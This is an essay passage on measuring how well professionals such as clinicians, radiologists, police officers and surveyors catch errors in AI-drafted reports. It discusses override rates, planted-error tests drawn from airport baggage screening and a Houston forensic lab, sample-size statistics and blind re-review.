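Most of the edits concerned clinical content, so these clinicians were doing more than tidying the prose. But the categories don't quite separate important edits from unimportant ones. Guo and colleagues counted a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as style, but in a surveyor's report on a cracked wall, adding "likely" could affect who pays. They counted adding that a patient lives with a spouse as content, though it may make no difference to the treatment.

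The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether a sign-off is substantive. Correcting a dose changes two or three words, while turning a long paragraph into bullet points may change dozens without altering a fact. An auditor would do better to ask whether the change could lead the reader to act differently.

Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that somebody had edited, so their study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. They also had no recordings of the consultations and did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct. Even a substantive edit is weak evidence about the rest of the note, since several doctors in Biro's experiment edited a faulty draft but left its error in.

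### Two hospitals with the same override rate

An override rate is not very informative by itself, as the earlier example of two radiology teams showed. Suppose the radiologists at two hospitals each rightly overturn 20 of 1,000 drafts, or 2%. At the first hospital, those were the only wrong drafts. At the second, 100 drafts were wrong, so the radiologists missed 80 and 8% of the hospital's reports go out wrong.

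The rate becomes useful once somebody has measured independently how many drafts are wrong. Reviewers can't have corrected more drafts than they overturned, so:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of drafts that are wrong

This limits the catch rate at the second hospital to 20% (2% ÷ 10%). The limit at the first hospital is 100%, but the actual catch rate could be lower because some of the overturned drafts might have been correct.

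*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends the same comparison for people who review AI decisions about software. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is true in the long run, but if 1% of drafts are wrong, even a perfect reviewer may well overturn none of the first 100. By the rule of three, about 300 drafts in a row without an overturn would be good evidence that a reviewer is missing errors.

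A hospital can also compare radiologists who receive drafts at random from the same queue. If most of them overturn 5% of their drafts and one overturns 0.5%, the hospital should review her cases. She may be careless, or her colleagues may be changing things that were fine.

### False threats in airport baggage

To measure the catch rate directly, an organisation needs drafts that it knows to be wrong. Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in a similar way. Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener could miss every one for years without anybody noticing, and people also get worse at finding things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The screener learns whether she caught it, and the software records her hit rate. At many airports under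 EU rules, a screener whose rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport had an average hit rate of 88% for fake weapons inserted into X-ray images. They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for how they chose the images, they estimated that 34% looked wrong, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images in which the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. If fakes like these are easier to spot than real weapons, the 88% overstates how well screeners detect real ones.

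Axon built a much cruder test into Draft One. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) reports that departments can set the software to insert absurd sentences into drafts, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said most agencies did not want the feature, as Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) also reports.

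An officer who leaves the squirrel in has almost certainly not read the draft, but an officer could read every sentence and delete the squirrel without comparing any of the draft with the footage. The FAS memo similarly argues that these errors are unlike the ones AI tends to make. It describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected reports with more realistic errors and missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. None of the officers had been trained to edit AI text.

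### Keeping planted errors out of issued reports

For a planted error to test a review, the reviewer must be able to find it by checking the source material but not from the draft's wording alone. In a parenting assessment, it might be a wrong number of missed visits, or the removal of a grandmother's reason for missing a meeting. A hospital or council could run the test like this:

1. The quality team collects real mistakes by the drafting software, including omissions, and uses them as models.
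2. One member puts an error into a sound draft. Another confirms that the altered draft really is wrong and that the source material shows it.
3. The reviewer receives the draft in her normal queue, with the usual time to check it.
4. When she signs, the software holds the report back, tells her about the planted error and shows her the original wording. She corrects the report if necessary and signs again.
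5. A member of the quality team checks the corrected report before the software releases it, then records whether she had caught the error.

The software should not plant an error unless the hold in step 4 is working. The test should exclude urgent cases, because a patient with a possible brain bleed can't wait for the quality team. It is safer to put closed cases into the queue under invented names, unconnected to any live record. I would use only closed cases for court experts, because an opponent who obtained the drafts of a live report would find a deliberate falsehood in them.

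The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has run a test of this kind since 2015, without AI drafts. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality team invents a suspect, prepares the evidence and submits it as if an officer had sent it. The target is for these invented cases to make up 5% of each section's casework. To keep fake fingerprints out of the state and national databases, the team enters them only in a local one under false names. The laboratory also compares DNA profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples, so that fake profiles don't reach the national system.

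By the end of 2018 the analysts had completed 901 fake cases and recognised 51 of them. The clues included suspiciously neat handwriting on the forms, fired bullets that looked too clean, and guns from the laboratory's own collection. An analyst who wrongly calls a real case fake pays a dollar. One who spots a fake gets a coffee-shop gift card and has to explain what gave it away, which helps the team disguise the next one.

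The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. But the analysts examined the evidence from scratch, with no AI answer to resist, so this is weak evidence of how well people review AI drafts. In one case the quality team's expected answer was wrong because the team had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. Step 2 above is meant to prevent such mistakes, which would otherwise count against a careful reviewer.

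Supplies were fairly cheap except in toxicology, but Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

### How many planted errors are enough

A radiologist who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 70%. Another 20 errors might have given a different figure. A simple way to estimate the uncertainty is to add two catches and two misses, which gives 16 out of 24, or *p* = 0.667. The 95% confidence interval is then:

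*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/24)

She probably catches between roughly 48% and 86% of the errors. A rate of 90% is therefore unlikely, but she could be missing half of them or only one in seven.

If a hospital wants to separate radiologists who catch 90% of errors from those who catch 70%, it can set a pass mark between those two rates.

| Planted errors per radiologist | Pass mark | Those who catch 90% but fail | Those who catch 70% but pass |
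|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

With 20 errors, the hospital would misjudge more than one in ten of each group, which is too many if failing has serious consequences. With 40, it would misjudge about one in twenty.

Comparing two groups takes more, because chance affects both results. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether training raised the catch rate from *p*₁ = 70% to *p*₂ = 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many planted errors before the training and as many again afterwards:

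*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

That comes to about 60 each time.

If one draft in a hundred contains a planted error, a radiologist who signs 50 drafts a day would take 80 working days to see 40 planted errors. A surveyor who signs two court reports a month would not see that many in her career. Her firm could pool everybody's results or set a separate exercise on old cases. Errors reviewed by the same person tend to have similar outcomes, so the true uncertainty in pooled results is larger than the formula suggests.

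The hospital must also count false overturns, which a tally of planted errors caught doesn't include.

### A second reader who hasn't seen the report

Planted errors may differ from the ones the software makes. To study real errors, an auditor can draw a random sample of signed reports and give a second professional the source material for each, without the draft, the signed report or the first reviewer's name. The second professional records her own findings. The auditor lists the differences that matter between her findings and the signed report, and a third professional settles each one without knowing which version is whose.

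If the second reader finds 15 wrong reports in a sample of 300, about 5% of signed reports are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If the auditor also assesses the saved drafts, the same sample gives the three quantities in the formula for errors after review: how many drafts were wrong, how many of those the first reviewer fixed, and how many sound drafts she made wrong. But if 10% of drafts are wrong, 300 reports include only about 30 wrong drafts, so the catch rate remains uncertain. Planted errors give a more precise estimate of the catch rate for the same effort, if they resemble real ones.

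Blinding the second reader matters. In Houston, a second firearms examiner can normally see the first one's conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 cases, and in eight of those cases the two examiners at first reached different conclusions, all of which they resolved by discussion. Some of those differences might never have come up if the second examiner had known the first one's conclusions.

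Radiologists have reviewed past reports both with and without being able to read them first. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme, a radiologist who looks up an old image for comparison can read the old report and also scores it. Borgstede and colleagues (2004), in *RADPEER Quality Assurance Program*, found disagreement in roughly 3% to 4% of cases. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010), in *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography (CT) Interpretation*, had three specialists interpret scans without seeing the earlier reports. The specialists found major discrepancies with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own.

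The two studies used different images and scoring, so blinding can't explain the whole gap. But a specialist can disagree with herself on a third of scans, so an auditor shouldn't treat every difference as an error. Unless someone settles the differences, blind re-review would make almost any radiologist look careless.

The EDPS points out that sampling finds errors only after they may have done harm, and does not help people whose cases are left out of the sample. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high. An organisation that does this has to weight the results to estimate its overall error rate, because the sample no longer represents all its reports.

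### What happened to the patient

Later events can sometimes show whether a signed report was right when a second reader can't. A hospital could follow 1,000 patients whose X-ray reports said "lungs clear" and see who is diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. It would then mix the original X-rays of those diagnosed with other patients' X-rays and ask radiologists who don't know the outcomes to look for nodules. If they can see one on the original image, the signed report was probably wrong. Without the mixing, the radiologists would expect cancer, and a faint shadow would look obvious.

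This takes at least a year, and it works only if the hospital learns the outcomes. If the man with the cough moves away, his missed nodule may never be counted. False alarms are easier to check, because a suspicious report usually leads to another scan within weeks. An audit that relied on the available follow-up could therefore count most of the false alarms but few of the misses.

Parenting assessments have no such later check, and complaints and appeals may be an unreliable substitute. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against relying on the number of complaints, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. Both could be true of a parent in a care case.

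### Objections from the people under review

A radiologist may reasonably resent software that times every report and logs every click. The records could end up in a disciplinary hearing or with a patient's lawyer, and if she expects that, she will arrange her work to look good in them. If the hospital counts edits, she can change "shows" to "demonstrates" in every draft, and if it measures time, she can leave reports open longer.

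Planted errors are harder to game and need less surveillance. The hospital only has to compare the altered draft with the version the reviewer signed, and doesn't need to know how long she took or where she clicked. She could still learn to recognize planted errors, or hear about one from a colleague. The Houston team had to stop giving similar fake drug samples to analysts who sat near each other, because the analysts kept noticing the resemblance.

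A good record can also help the reviewer. Hundl and colleagues mention that Houston's analysts can use their results in court as evidence of their accuracy. An employer could reduce the threat further by agreeing in advance who sees individual results. It could also respond to a first poor result with training or more time, since a low catch rate may be due to a schedule that allows only two minutes per report.

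People also behave differently when they know they are taking a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* also notes that declared tests may inflate accuracy.

Reviewers who know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones, may check every draft more carefully. That is good for patients and is partly why airports use false threats. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the testing continues, so a hospital that stops testing can no longer quote it. Reviewers might also focus on spotting the planted errors. Houston's gift cards made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme, and Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners may look for signs of a projected image instead of searching for weapons.

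### Audits of AI drafts so far

Few organisations have published the results of audits of AI-drafted reports. Stephen Redfearn, the police chief in Boulder, Colorado, announced monthly audits in which supervisors would compare Draft One reports with body-camera footage, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025). Footage is a good standard for checking much of a police report, but the supervisors would apparently read the report as well, so it could sway them too.

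The Boulder Police Department's public page on Draft One describes a study by Axon in which 24 experts scored 120 reports, some written with Draft One, for comprehensiveness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. The scores don't measure whether a report matched what happened, and the page gives no audit results.

Before Oklahoma City's police started using Draft One, officers compared its reports with their own. They left about half the drafts unchanged and added missing information to the rest, a detective told the COPS Office. This was a sensible way to test the drafts, but it could not show whether officers would notice the same gaps once they stopped writing their own reports.

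Northwestern's blind peer review of 800 X-ray reports, described earlier, is still one of the more informative published checks in hospitals. But it compared finished reports and did not measure how many wrong drafts the radiologists had corrected. No hospital, regulator or public body appears to have published how often its own professionals catch errors planted in their everyday AI drafts.

Regulators also have few testable standards for human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that without them, an organisation could justify almost any form of oversight after the fact as the best possible. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

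Two surveyors in a small practice can hardly run an experiment with planted errors on their own. Their professional body could send the same set of flawed drafts to hundreds of small firms each year, much as outside suppliers already send tests to accredited forensic laboratories. The surveyors would know they were being tested, so their scores would probably overstate how well they review ordinary drafts. The test would still help a surveyor who missed half the errors to learn of the problem before a barrister discovered it.
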